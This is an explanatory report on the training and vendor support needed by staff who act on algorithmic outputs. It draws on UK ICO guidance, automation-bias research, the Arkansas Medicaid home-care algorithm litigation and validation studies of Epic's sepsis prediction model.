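# People who act on AI outputs at work: the skills, training and vendor support they need, and what happens without them

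## What implementers do and what they need to know

Organisations increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to help make decisions about people, such as whom to interview for a job or which patient to examine first. Often the software produces an output, such as a number, a ranked list, a photograph or a paragraph of text, and a worker considers it alongside other evidence and decides what to do. In UK guidance, this worker is called the implementer, and the person the decision is about is called the decision recipient. Implementers include nurses, caseworkers, police officers, loan staff and recruiters. They know their own trade but seldom know much about statistics, and they may still have to explain to someone why a decision was made.

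The two terms come from *Explaining decisions made with AI*, guidance by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, and The Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science and AI. Hackston (2021), in *Reflecting on the first year of the ‘Explaining decisions made with AI’*, dates the guidance to May 2020 and links its purpose to trust, because the economic benefits of AI depend on people believing that organisations will use their information fairly. The guidance has one part mainly for compliance staff, one for technical teams and one for senior managers, but none mainly for implementers. They have to learn what they need to know from a manager or an engineer who has read it for them.

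The ICO's *Organisational roles and functions for explaining AI* defines the implementer as someone who relies on a model to supplement or complete an everyday task with a human in the loop, meaning that a person takes part in each decision before it takes effect. The implementer gets some explanation of what drove the result, either from the model itself, if it is simple enough to read, or from a separate tool that shows, for example, how much each factor counted. The implementer then considers this explanation with other evidence and decides how to proceed.

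Many employers buy their model from a vendor. The ICO says they should make sure that the vendor provides enough training and support for implementers to understand the model. Otherwise implementers "may not have the skills and knowledge to deploy the system responsibly", or to give decision recipients accurate explanations. The employer cannot leave this to the vendor, because the organisation that controls the personal data remains primarily responsible for being able to explain decisions. If an off-the-shelf product has no built-in means of explanation, the buyer may need a second model alongside it to provide one.

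The guidance is advice rather than law, and the ICO has marked it as under review since the Data (Use and Access) Act became law on 19 June 2025. The Act's rewritten UK rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. They apply to significant decisions made without "meaningful human involvement", a test that matters to employers who screen job applicants. Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 also require the ICO to write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). Local Government Lawyer's *ICO sets out plans for statutory AI code of practice* reports that guidance for organisations that buy AI tools is also coming. In mid-November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the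 regulator's AI and automated-decision guidance as forthcoming. For now, the 2020 text is probably the ICO's fullest account of what an implementer should know.

### What drops out on the way to the person affected

An invented example shows why the vendor's support matters. Suppose a council buys a model to predict which tenants will fall behind with the rent, so that housing officers can visit them early. The developer knows that the training data came from tenants in three large cities, that "behind" meant eight weeks' rent, and that the model does worse on people with irregular wages. The vendor's sales staff reduce this to a brochure with a single accuracy figure, leaving out the definition of "behind" and the warning about irregular wages.

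At the council, a product manager (the ICO's term for whoever sets a system's requirements and looks after it through its life) decides how high a score must be to trigger a visit. The officers have time for about 135 visits a quarter, so the manager picks the score that yields about 135 names. The housing officer's screen then shows a name and a red flag. She cannot tell that the flag reflects her team's workload as much as the level of risk. She knows things the developer never will, such as that the tenant started a new job last week, but she has no way to feed them back into the model. The tenant receives a letter about "an assessment of your account" and cannot dispute the facts behind it because nobody has disclosed them.

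The ICO describes the remedy as translation, in which someone at each step restates the reasoning behind a statistical output for the next audience, whether that is the implementer, the compliance team, senior management or the decision recipient. Senior managers need only a high-level understanding and assurances from the product manager. Compliance staff who answer complaints need a more detailed understanding and training in how to convey it. Some detail can be lost harmlessly, since no housing officer needs the developer's code, but the people who simplify rarely know which details the next person will need. For example, a brochure writer might leave out irregular wages because nothing suggests they matter, and a housing officer who deals with many agency workers would have no reason to ask about them.

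### Reading a score

*Task 5* of the ICO's guidance, which covers preparing implementers, asks employers to teach the statistical basics: that a model's results are probabilistic, how to read signs of uncertainty such as confidence intervals and error bars, and that there can be trade-offs between different measures of performance. It also asks trainers to avoid portraying AI systems as human-like. The regulator does not define the performance measures there, but five terms cover most of what an implementer will encounter.

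A score is a number that expresses how strongly the model associates a person's data with some outcome. Some scores are probabilities, but others are ranks or bands, where a 10 does not necessarily mean half the risk of a 20. The threshold is the score at which the system raises an alert or recommends an action. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, and positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. For example, among tenants given a 30 per cent chance of falling behind on rent, about 30 per cent do.

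People often confuse sensitivity, the share of true cases that a model flags, with positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct. Suppose a council has 1,000 tenants, of whom 50 will fall behind on rent. The model flags 40 of those 50, a sensitivity of 80 per cent. It also flags one in ten of the other 950, which adds 95 false alarms. Of the 135 flagged tenants, 40 are true cases, so the positive predictive value is about 30 per cent. An officer who thinks "80 per cent" means that four flags in five are correct will be wrong about most of the tenants on her list.

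The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

The base rate is how common the outcome is among the people whom the model scores. If the council moves the same model to a district where only 10 tenants in 1,000 fall behind, the model flags 8 of them and 99 others, and the positive predictive value drops to about 7 per cent. A vendor's figures from one customer's population can therefore mislead another customer's staff. Moving the threshold does not solve this problem, because a lower threshold catches more true cases but usually increases false alarms even faster, while a higher one spares people needless visits but misses more of those in trouble.

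Calibration raises the different difficulty of applying a fact about a group to one person. The ICO wants implementers to understand that a model's results rest on correlations across a population and do not refer to the individual's actual circumstances. *What is ADM?* (2026), a draft for the ICO's new guidance on automated decisions, likewise says that what is true of a large part of a population may not be true of any one member, and that predictions always have a margin of error.

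This is right, but implementers can wrongly take it to mean that a score is no evidence about an individual. A calibrated 30 per cent is decent evidence about a tenant if the officer knows nothing else about them. The officer should ask whether she knows something that the model did not have. If the tenant has lost her job and the model had no employment data, the officer should worry more than she would from the score alone. If the model already used the tenant's fall in income, raising the estimate because of the job loss counts the same fact twice. The officer can only tell which situation she is in if someone has given her a list of the model's inputs and the date of the data.

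### Explaining the model and justifying the decision

Suppose the tenant asks to move to a larger flat and the officer refuses because of the flag. A tool supplied with the model lists the factors that raised the tenant's score, with a recent change of bank account first. This may accurately explain how the model reached its output, but it does not justify the refusal, because the council has no rule against changing banks and a new account does not make anyone less able to pay. The officer would need a ground that the council may properly consider, such as the tenant's income relative to the higher rent, and that ground would have to survive a challenge from the tenant.

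The guidance partly conflates these two things. The fourth task in the ICO's *Summary of the tasks to undertake* is to turn the model's rationale into reasons that people can use, which the regulator describes as translating the mathematics into everyday language "to justify the outcome". But putting a correlation into plain language does not make it a ground for refusing someone a flat. The ICO comes closer to what is needed in its advice on training, which asks implementers for well-founded arguments that the people affected, including the most vulnerable, can understand and assess for themselves.

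One item on the training checklist needs care. The ICO wants implementers to use their knowledge of the field, or of the decision recipient's circumstances, to choose which correlations are consequential enough to mention. This can spare the tenant a list of forty variables, but it can also lead the officer to choose reasons for how they sound. If she decided because of the flag, but cites income because it sounds sensible and leaves out the bank account because it sounds silly, she gives the tenant a false account. It is safer for the officer to explain separately what part the score played and on what grounds she decided. This also forces her to notice when she has no grounds apart from the score.

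### Automation bias and automation distrust

The ICO asks employers to train implementers against two opposite errors. Automation bias is following a system's output, or failing to look further, when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. Automation distrust is disregarding a correct output out of general scepticism. The ICO adds that automation bias can arise because staff may fear being held liable if they go against the system and things turn out badly. An employer can unintentionally make this bias worse by requiring a written reason for an override (a decision that departs from the system's recommendation) but not for agreement, since agreeing then takes less work.

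Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, had been describing these problems for decades. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of the rest. The operator must then watch for rare faults, but even a motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on an uneventful display for more than about half an hour. The operator also needs skills to take over in an emergency, but these fade with disuse. Finally, a company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether the computer is doing the job well, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

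The half-hour limit matters less for a housing officer, because she works through one file at a time rather than watching a dial. The puzzle about checking still applies, but she can ring the tenant, whereas the plant operator mostly had the same readings as the computer and less time to think about them. Her check is useful to the extent that she brings in evidence from outside the model. If she only looks at the score and the data behind it and asks herself whether it seems about right, Bainbridge's objection applies in full.

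In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley classified failures in the use of automation by who commits them. Misuse occurs when operators rely too much on the automation. Disuse occurs when they neglect it, commonly because of false alarms. These often result from someone setting the balance between false alarms and missed cases without considering the base rate. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without regard for the effect on human performance, and it encourages both misuse and disuse.

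Their account of disuse complicates the ICO's picture of automation distrust, which is mainly about people who are sceptical of AI in general. In the council's second district, an officer would have to visit about 13 flagged tenants to find one in difficulty. After a few months of mostly false alarms, she would probably stop taking flags seriously, even if she had no prejudice against computers. Training may help with general scepticism, but an officer who has had a year of false alarms needs a different threshold or a better model.

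*Automation*, Skitka's report to the US space agency NASA, describes a well-known experiment on misuse. In it, 80 students flew eight short simulated flights, keeping a joystick on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the gauges were always accurate but the aid was not. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

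| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, of the 6 that the aid failed to announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | none given |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Retellings often omit the bottom row, which shows that the aid helped overall. But it made students less accurate on the 12 events where it failed. Subtracting Skitka's subtotals shows that students with the aid got about 5.6 of those 12 right, compared with about 11.8 for students without it. An employer who measured only average accuracy would have called the aid a success and missed these extra errors. When the decisions are about people, such errors affect particular people, who aren't helped by a better average.

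The students had been told that the aid made mistakes, and they believed it. They estimated its reliability at about 81 per cent, when it was 94 per cent, and still followed most of its wrong instructions. So telling staff that a system makes mistakes, which is the cheapest form of training and I suspect the most common, is weak protection.

They were undergraduates who had done two practice runs and had to operate a joystick at the same time. A professional with time to read a file might well do better, but pilots in one simulation did not. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the cockpit display falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of fire were available. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, then wrote on a questionnaire that such a message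 alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

Specific training seems to work better than a general caution, up to a point. In another experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training on automation bias and the errors it causes reduced the number of wrong instructions people followed. It did not reduce the number of events they missed when the aid gave no alert, and working in pairs helped with neither problem. The training may have helped only with wrong instructions because they give people something to question, while a missing alert gives them no prompt to check. The only defence against missed events is to check routinely even without an alert, and employers have to leave time for that.

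More recent research on AI advice has not settled what works. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people accepted correct advice and rejected incorrect advice. They count seven studies in which an intervention improved this, five in which one made it worse and six with no explicit effect. The participants in 20 of the 22 were novices, so the findings may not apply to experienced staff. The review also distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. Employers cannot establish whether staff can tell good advice from bad by surveying how they feel about a tool or counting how often they agree with it.

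Bainbridge argued that this kind of knowledge develops through use and feedback on the results, and that people who receive it only as classroom theory will not understand or remember much of it. The ICO also asks for training built on examples, but it sets no minimum number of hours and no test of whether an implementer has learned anything. A housing officer would probably learn more from working through fifty old cases with known outcomes, including some that the model got badly wrong, than from watching a presentation on cognitive bias. Bainbridge also thought that the most successful systems, those that rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training, which a salesperson is unlikely to tell a buyer.

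### What a vendor can supply

The ICO speaks of "sufficient training and support" without itemising it. Most of what an implementer lacks in the council example is something that only the vendor has, or that the vendor could produce at far less cost than the buyer:

- A statement of intended use, with the outcome that the model predicts, the inputs it uses and the population behind the training data. The housing officer would have learned from it that the vendor built the model to plan visits and never tested it for deciding who may move to a larger flat.
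- Error rates at the threshold the buyer has chosen, for each group of people it affects. The buyer may have to supply local data for this, because the positive predictive value depends on the local base rate.
- Training on real cases, including the model's known failures, with repeats when the vendor changes the model or new staff arrive.
- A tool that shows which factors moved an individual score, and an honest note on how faithfully it represents a complicated model.
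- A named contact for doubtful outputs, who can find out whether a strange score comes from a data error, and who passes recurring complaints to the developers.

A vendor has commercial reasons to withhold some of the information implementers need, especially error rates by group, and the buyer's best chance to insist on it is before signing the contract. Even a vendor that shares everything it has does not know the tenants or the council's rules, and it cannot give a housing officer the time to make a phone call or the authority to disagree with a red flag.

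When something goes wrong in work that relies on AI outputs, the first explanation is often that a worker trusted the computer too much or ignored it. Testing that explanation requires finding out what the worker saw on the screen, what they had been taught about it, and what the supplier had provided. It also requires finding out what the person affected was told and what happened to that person afterwards.

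## Arkansas: cuts in home care that officials could not explain

Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes, pays for aides who help some elderly and disabled people at home with washing, dressing and eating. In Arkansas, nurses decided how many hours of help each person received until January 2016, when the state's Department of Human Services began using an algorithm instead. Many people lost hours, and senior officials later testified that they could not explain how the algorithm worked.

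Nurses lost the power to set home care hours in stages. According to *ARChoices*, a briefing by Legal Aid of Arkansas, the non-profit law firm that sued the state, a nurse before 2013 visited each applicant, asked about 30 questions and set the hours. From 2013 she asked more than 280 questions using a system called ArPath but still set the hours herself, up to about 48 a week for older people and 56 for younger disabled adults. In 2016 the state merged the programmes for these two groups into one, ARChoices, which served more than 8,000 people. Nurses still asked the questions, but software now used the answers to set the hours.

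### From 280 answers to a number of hours

The algorithm used a method called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs), which researchers had developed for nursing homes. In 2000 Bjorkgren, Fries and Shugarman, in *A RUG-III Case-Mix System for Home Care*, adapted it using data on 804 people in Michigan. The method groups people who use similar amounts of care, so that a payer can set fair rates or compare one agency with another. In outline, the published version sorts a person as follows:

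1. It checks for therapy, treatments, diagnoses and behaviour that qualify the person for one of seven ranked categories: special rehabilitation, extensive services, special care, clinically complex, impaired cognition, behaviour problems and reduced physical functions. The person goes into the highest category they qualify for, and anyone who qualifies for nothing else goes into the last. Some categories also require a certain level of dependence.
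2. It adds up how much help the person needs with using the toilet, eating, moving in bed and getting in or out of it. The total, from 4 to 15, determines the group within the category.
3. For the most independent people in several categories, it also counts whether they depend on others to prepare meals, manage medicines or use the phone.

Arkansas used a version with 23 groups and assigned a fixed number of weekly hours to each. Canadian care organisations use 23 groups to guide planning and resource allocation, according to the Canadian Institute for Health Information's *Resource Utilization Groups III Home Care (RUG-III-HC) Job Aid* (2017).

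A hypothetical woman who scores 8 for dependence and has none of the listed conditions lands in the bottom category, in the group for scores of 6 to 8. If the nurse also records a fever with vomiting, the woman qualifies for special care, four categories higher, in the group for scores of 7 to 13. She needs the same help with washing and eating in both cases, and the fever will probably pass within days, but the state normally reassessed people only once a year. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who fought the cuts, said in press coverage quoted by Slashdot that one point for a recent fever or an open pressure sore could make a huge difference.

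Arkansas used the groups to set hours of paid care, but even in the Michigan study the groups were only loosely related to the cost of each person's care. They accounted for 33.7 per cent of the variation in cost when unpaid help from relatives was included, and 26.3 per cent for paid care alone. The figure for paid care fell to 7 per cent when the researchers left out people receiving therapy, whom the method sorts by a service they already get.

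The ranking of the categories was also questionable. In Michigan, the 41 most dependent people in the bottom category received about twice the average amount of care, weighted by cost. That was more than people in the special care category received, although there were only 22 of them. A state that reserved the most hours for the higher categories would risk giving too little to someone who needed help with everything but had no condition on the list. Arkansas seems to have done something like this. *Judge*, a May 2018 newspaper report by Davis, cites Legal Aid figures showing that in November 2016 one person had qualified for the maximum of 81 hours and 158 people for 46, while everyone else assessed had 37 or fewer.

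### What came out in court

Ethel Jacobs was 90, had advanced dementia, could not leave her bed and was fed through a tube. Aides looked after her for 46 hours a week while her son worked, until an assessment in February 2016 cut her care to 35 hours. The same process cut the hours of Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy and whose parents provided his care, from 56 to 32. Legal Aid sued for both of them in federal court. Ledgerwood left the case after winning an administrative appeal, and Jacobs's claims went to trial that October.

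Craig Cloud, who ran the division responsible for the programme, and members of his senior staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it. According to Legal Aid, the nurses did not know how it worked either. The department also admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind each group's hours. So even if it had been able to explain fully to Jacobs's son why she belonged in her group, it could not have told him why that group got 35 hours.

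A vendor had put the method into software for the department, and the software placed her in the wrong category. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts*, Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who invented the method and co-wrote the Michigan study, found that she belonged in a more severe category. Fries had some interest in blaming the software rather than his method, but the two results could not both be right.

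The Markup (2020) reported that advocates discovered a wider error during the litigation: the vendor had inadvertently failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which lowered the hours of hundreds of people. The press accounts of this error trace back to the lawyers who fought the cuts, and the federal judge's two-page written judgment contains no finding on the software. A nurse given only the number of hours could not have caught the mistake. If the vendor had also shown her the category and the answers that led to it, she could at least have checked whether they reflected the diagnosis she had entered.

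A department review in May 2016 found that 47 per cent of people had lost hours. Davis adds that 43 per cent had gained hours and 10 per cent had seen no change. Legal Aid says about 4,000 people lost hours, a figure that applies the 47 per cent to the whole programme. Davis describes the 47 per cent as a share of those assessed by then, so the number at that date may have been lower. The department gave no figures for the size of the gains and losses.

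### What the federal court decided about explanation

The Fourteenth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution forbids a state to take away someone's property without due process of law, and courts treat some public benefits as property for this purpose. The state must tell the person what it intends to do and why, and give them a chance to contest it. In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), Judge D. P. Marshall of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ruled for Jacobs on her notice claims under the Due Process Clause and the Medicaid Act. The department could not reduce her hours until it explained its specific reasons in writing. Davis reports in *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit* that Jacobs died eleven days after the ruling.

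Marshall rejected her claim about "ascertainable standards", roughly the argument that a state must make decisions using definite rules that people can find out. In July he had also declined to block ArPath itself, according to the docket in Justia's *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016). The state could therefore keep an algorithm that its officials did not understand, as long as it gave each person adequate reasons for a cut. Those officials probably could not have written the reasons without help from the vendor or Fries.

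Many people's care was cut because the state had changed its method, even though their health had not improved. In a useful letter, the department would have admitted this and named the person's group and the answers that put them there. The department promised to fix its notices for everyone, and by 2017 it was sending an 18-page assessment report with each notice. People could use the report to find a wrong answer, but only if they knew which answers counted. Legal Aid was still telling clients to ask for dismissal of any cut if they could not understand the notice.

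### What the state courts decided about procedure

In January 2017 Ledgerwood and six others sued in state court. Legal Aid of Arkansas (2017) said that the seven had lost an average of 43 per cent of their services, and that the cuts had left them sitting in their own waste and going without meals. Their legal argument, however, was about how the state had adopted the new method. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, Judge Wendell Griffen agreed on 14 May 2018 that the department's public notice had failed to describe the nature and significance of the change. He barred the department from using the algorithm until it adopted a proper rule.

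Within days the department brought the same method back under an emergency rule, which needed no public comment. Griffen suspended the rule and held the department in contempt. In *Ark. Dep't of Human Servs. v. Ledgerwood* (2019), a majority of the Arkansas Supreme Court reversed the contempt finding because Griffen's order had required only that the department "properly" adopt a rule, and the emergency process met that requirement. By then the dispute had little practical effect because the department had held five public hearings and adopted a permanent rule, and Griffen had lifted his ban on 8 October 2018, as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

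None of these state rulings required the algorithm to be accurate, or anyone at the department to understand it. The ban also hurt people outside the lawsuit, because the department said it had no other approved way to award hours. By the end of August 2018, 1,869 new enrollees were waiting for hours, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The head of one agency for older people agreed that the cuts were wrong, but said 30 hours is a lot to someone who has none.

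### A simpler system and the same complaint

Legislators had told the department they did not want to keep RUGs, and a different method replaced it in January 2019. The new method based hours on the estimated minutes a person needed for tasks such as dressing and eating, and capped yearly costs at $5,000, $20,000 or $30,000 depending on need, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. Recipients could follow this calculation far more easily than how RUGs had sorted people into groups.

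Even so, the complaints about unexplained cuts returned. Jacquelyn Dearmore, a 71-year-old with leukaemia, had her home care cut from 33 hours to 24 in December 2019, although she had appealed in time to keep her hours until a hearing. In a lawsuit reported by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, she alleged that the department's notices again failed to explain cuts, and that for about 20 months nobody at the department was responsible for checking which appeals entitled people to keep their care.

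The new system classed 30 per cent of people on the programme as ineligible for any care, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the lawyers who sued. The lawyers had brought claims against individual officials, and the state settled for almost $500,000. It also agreed to repair the appeals process, give better reasons for cuts and keep key statistics. The new system's simpler calculation evidently did not produce better letters by itself, since someone still had to write the reasons and answer the appeals.

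### Whether the nurses were in the loop

From 2013 to 2015, nurses had the 280 answers in front of them and set the hours, which made them more or less implementers in the ICO's sense. From 2016 they collected data in every case but had no part in deciding the hours. Teaching them about automation bias would have been pointless, because they could not override the result.

The nurses still influenced the result through their answers. ArPath generally asked the nurse to rate help with a task on a scale from 0 (independent) to 6 (total dependence), and she had to use some judgement to distinguish "limited" from "extensive" assistance. But a nurse who did not know how the sorting worked could not tell which ratings mattered. She needed training in consistent scoring and a list of the conditions that moved people between categories, though the list would also have made it easier to adjust her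 answers to get a result she thought fair.

Someone with the power to change the outcome became involved only if the recipient appealed. Recipients who appealed within 10 days kept their old hours during the appeal, but those who lost owed the state for the extra care. A hearing officer restored Ledgerwood's hours because the department had not adequately explained the cut, a defect anyone could see without understanding the algorithm.

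The state had a serious argument for taking away nurses' discretion. If one nurse is generous and another strict, two people with the same needs get different hours without knowing it. Arkansas called the old system ripe for favouritism and the new one much more objective, according to the Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*. Federal officials also objected to discretion, and in June 2018 one wrote that the federal Medicaid agency would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

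Recipients replied that nobody had shown any such bias in Arkansas. The department could have looked for it by sending two nurses separately to the same homes and comparing the hours they gave. The algorithm gave 43 per cent of people more hours, which fits the claim that nurses had been inconsistent, but almost any new formula would have raised some people's hours and cut others'. The algorithm guaranteed the same hours only when the recorded answers were the same, so a strict nurse could still leave someone with less care.

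Fries defended the method but not the way Arkansas introduced it. He had advised the state to phase in changes for existing recipients and to give people some room to adjust the results, and he said officials ignored him. He was less worried that few people could follow the algorithm, saying, "My washing machine isn't simple." But people can judge a washing machine by whether the clothes are clean. Jacobs's son could see that 35 hours were too few, but he could not tell whether they came from a policy he disliked or a mistake he could get corrected.

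### How other states draw the line

Arkansas was unusual mainly because so much came out in court. Osman, Paul and Weil (2025) found in *Calculated Need*, a study for the advocacy group Upturn, that every state uses automated tools to help decide who is eligible for home care under Medicaid. These tools assess eligibility, not hours of care. Federal law requires applicants to need the level of care that an institution would provide, but each state defines that level, typically with private consultants. Many states keep the details from the public.

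Through records requests and published documents, Osman and colleagues obtained substantial information on the algorithms used in Mississippi, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey and Washington, DC. The five algorithms count different questions from the assessment, give the answers different weights and set different minimum ratings before an answer counts. A person who qualifies in New Jersey might not qualify after moving to Washington, DC. The consistency that Arkansas wanted therefore applies only within the state, and an assessor who tells an applicant "you do not need this level of care" is only reporting that the applicant does not meet that state's criteria.

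Osman and colleagues conclude that no such algorithm can be good, because its purpose is to ration care rather than to measure need. The variation between states supports their view that the line is a political choice. It does not show that applicants would do better without an algorithm, since Arkansas's nurses also worked under weekly limits the state had set. Lawyers can at least obtain and test a written formula, as Legal Aid did when it compared the vendor's result for Jacobs with the inventor's.

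## Sepsis alerts in hospitals: a bought model and a home-built one

Sepsis is an infection that leads to organ failure and often death. Early treatment saves lives, but early sepsis can look like many other conditions. Many hospitals therefore use software that monitors patients' electronic records and alerts staff when someone seems to be at risk. A nurse or doctor who receives an alert has to judge what to do about it, unlike the Arkansas nurses, who had no say in what their algorithm decided.

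In 2018 Epic Systems, whose patient record software runs in more than half of US hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 and updates the score about every 15 minutes. In the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Karandeep Singh, a doctor at the university who has studied the model, described the score as the percentage chance that a patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

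According to Epic's own figures, quoted in CAP Today's *Using predictive analytics to gauge sepsis risk*, 16 per cent of alerts were correct when the alert threshold was set at 4 per cent, and half were correct when it was set at 40 per cent. Nurses at two hospitals with different thresholds could therefore see the same warning and have good reason to respond differently.

### What one alert is worth

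Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, using a threshold of 6. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. The model raised alerts in 6,971 and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. Subtraction gives the other figures:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
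|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of about 33 per cent, so it missed about two cases in three. Of the 6,971 patients it flagged, 843 had sepsis, a positive predictive value of about 12 per cent, so staff would have to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

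Before any alert, a patient's risk of sepsis was the base rate of 6.6 per cent. An alert raised it to 12 per cent, which is reason to check on the patient but not, by itself, to start antibiotics. Without an alert, the risk was still 5.4 per cent (1,709 ÷ 31,484), only slightly below the base rate, so a nurse who was already worried about a patient should not have been reassured by the absence of an alert.

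As with the council's model, these figures would change with the base rate. The model was also less accurate in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

### Epic's reply and the problem of timing

Epic objected that the researchers had used a "hypothetical configuration" with a low threshold (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). The company said a low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. But the researchers' threshold, 6, was the one Michigan's hospital operations committee had chosen for real alerts, and it was within Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8 (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation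 of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*). At that threshold the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and a higher one would have missed even more.

Epic had a better point about 183 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics in time. It said the model would probably have caught these patients, whom staff might otherwise have missed. That is one such patient for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert. A hospital might accept that ratio if each check took a minute, but probably not if each check took a nurse away from someone who was plainly ill.

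Epic also said, in *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021), that clinicians could hover over the score to see which factors it took into account, and that each health system had a tool for checking the model on its own patients. This is much more than the Arkansas nurses had. However, a list of factors does not show a nurse how often alerts are correct on her ward, so someone at the hospital has to run the check and tell her the result.

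Much of the dispute was about what counts as predicting sepsis. Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, while Michigan found 0.63. This measure is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. Singh explained the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, so it had in effect trained the model to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis.

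The model also used antibiotics as one of its inputs. A doctor who suspected sepsis might order antibiotics, which could push up the score and trigger an alert about something the doctor already knew. To find out how much this mattered, Kamran and colleagues measured accuracy on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations three times, each time discarding more of the later scores:

| Scores included | Area under the curve | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
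|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those that also came before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test, which doctors place when they suspect sepsis. Before any of these orders, the model did no better than chance. Part of the drop occurred because there is less data early in a hospital stay. The score of a basic comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but the score of Epic's model fell further. A nurse could have watched the alerts for months and found them fairly accurate, yet learned nothing from them that the doctors did not already suspect.

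### Alert fatigue

Staff who receive many alerts, most of them false, tend to stop paying attention. Hospitals call this alert fatigue, and it is a case of what Parasuraman and Riley called disuse. In April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because nurses reported too many of them, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. The paper adds that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are stretched.

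Hospital rules can stop nurses from ignoring alerts without making the alerts more useful. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, estimated in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) that about half of the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team were false. Bedside staff still had to assess every one, which took them away from patients they already knew were at high risk.

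Staff can also give an alert too much authority. The same article describes an elderly woman who arrived at a Nevada emergency department with very low blood pressure and triggered a sepsis alert. The charge nurse told Adam Hart, another nurse, to start intravenous fluids, as the hospital's protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone and feared that her failing kidneys could not cope with the fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse repeated the order because of the alert, and Hart refused. A doctor who overheard them prescribed a drug that raised the woman's blood pressure without adding fluid.

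This is Hart's account, and the hospital would not comment on the case. If it is right, he followed the ICO's guidance for implementers by weighing the output against other evidence. But the alert reached him as an instruction from a senior colleague, so a course on reading scores would not have helped him much. The protocol should have had an exception for patients on dialysis, and the charge nurse needed to know that an alert is not a diagnosis.

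### How Epic's model performs now

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. To compare the health systems fairly, the researchers set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

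| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

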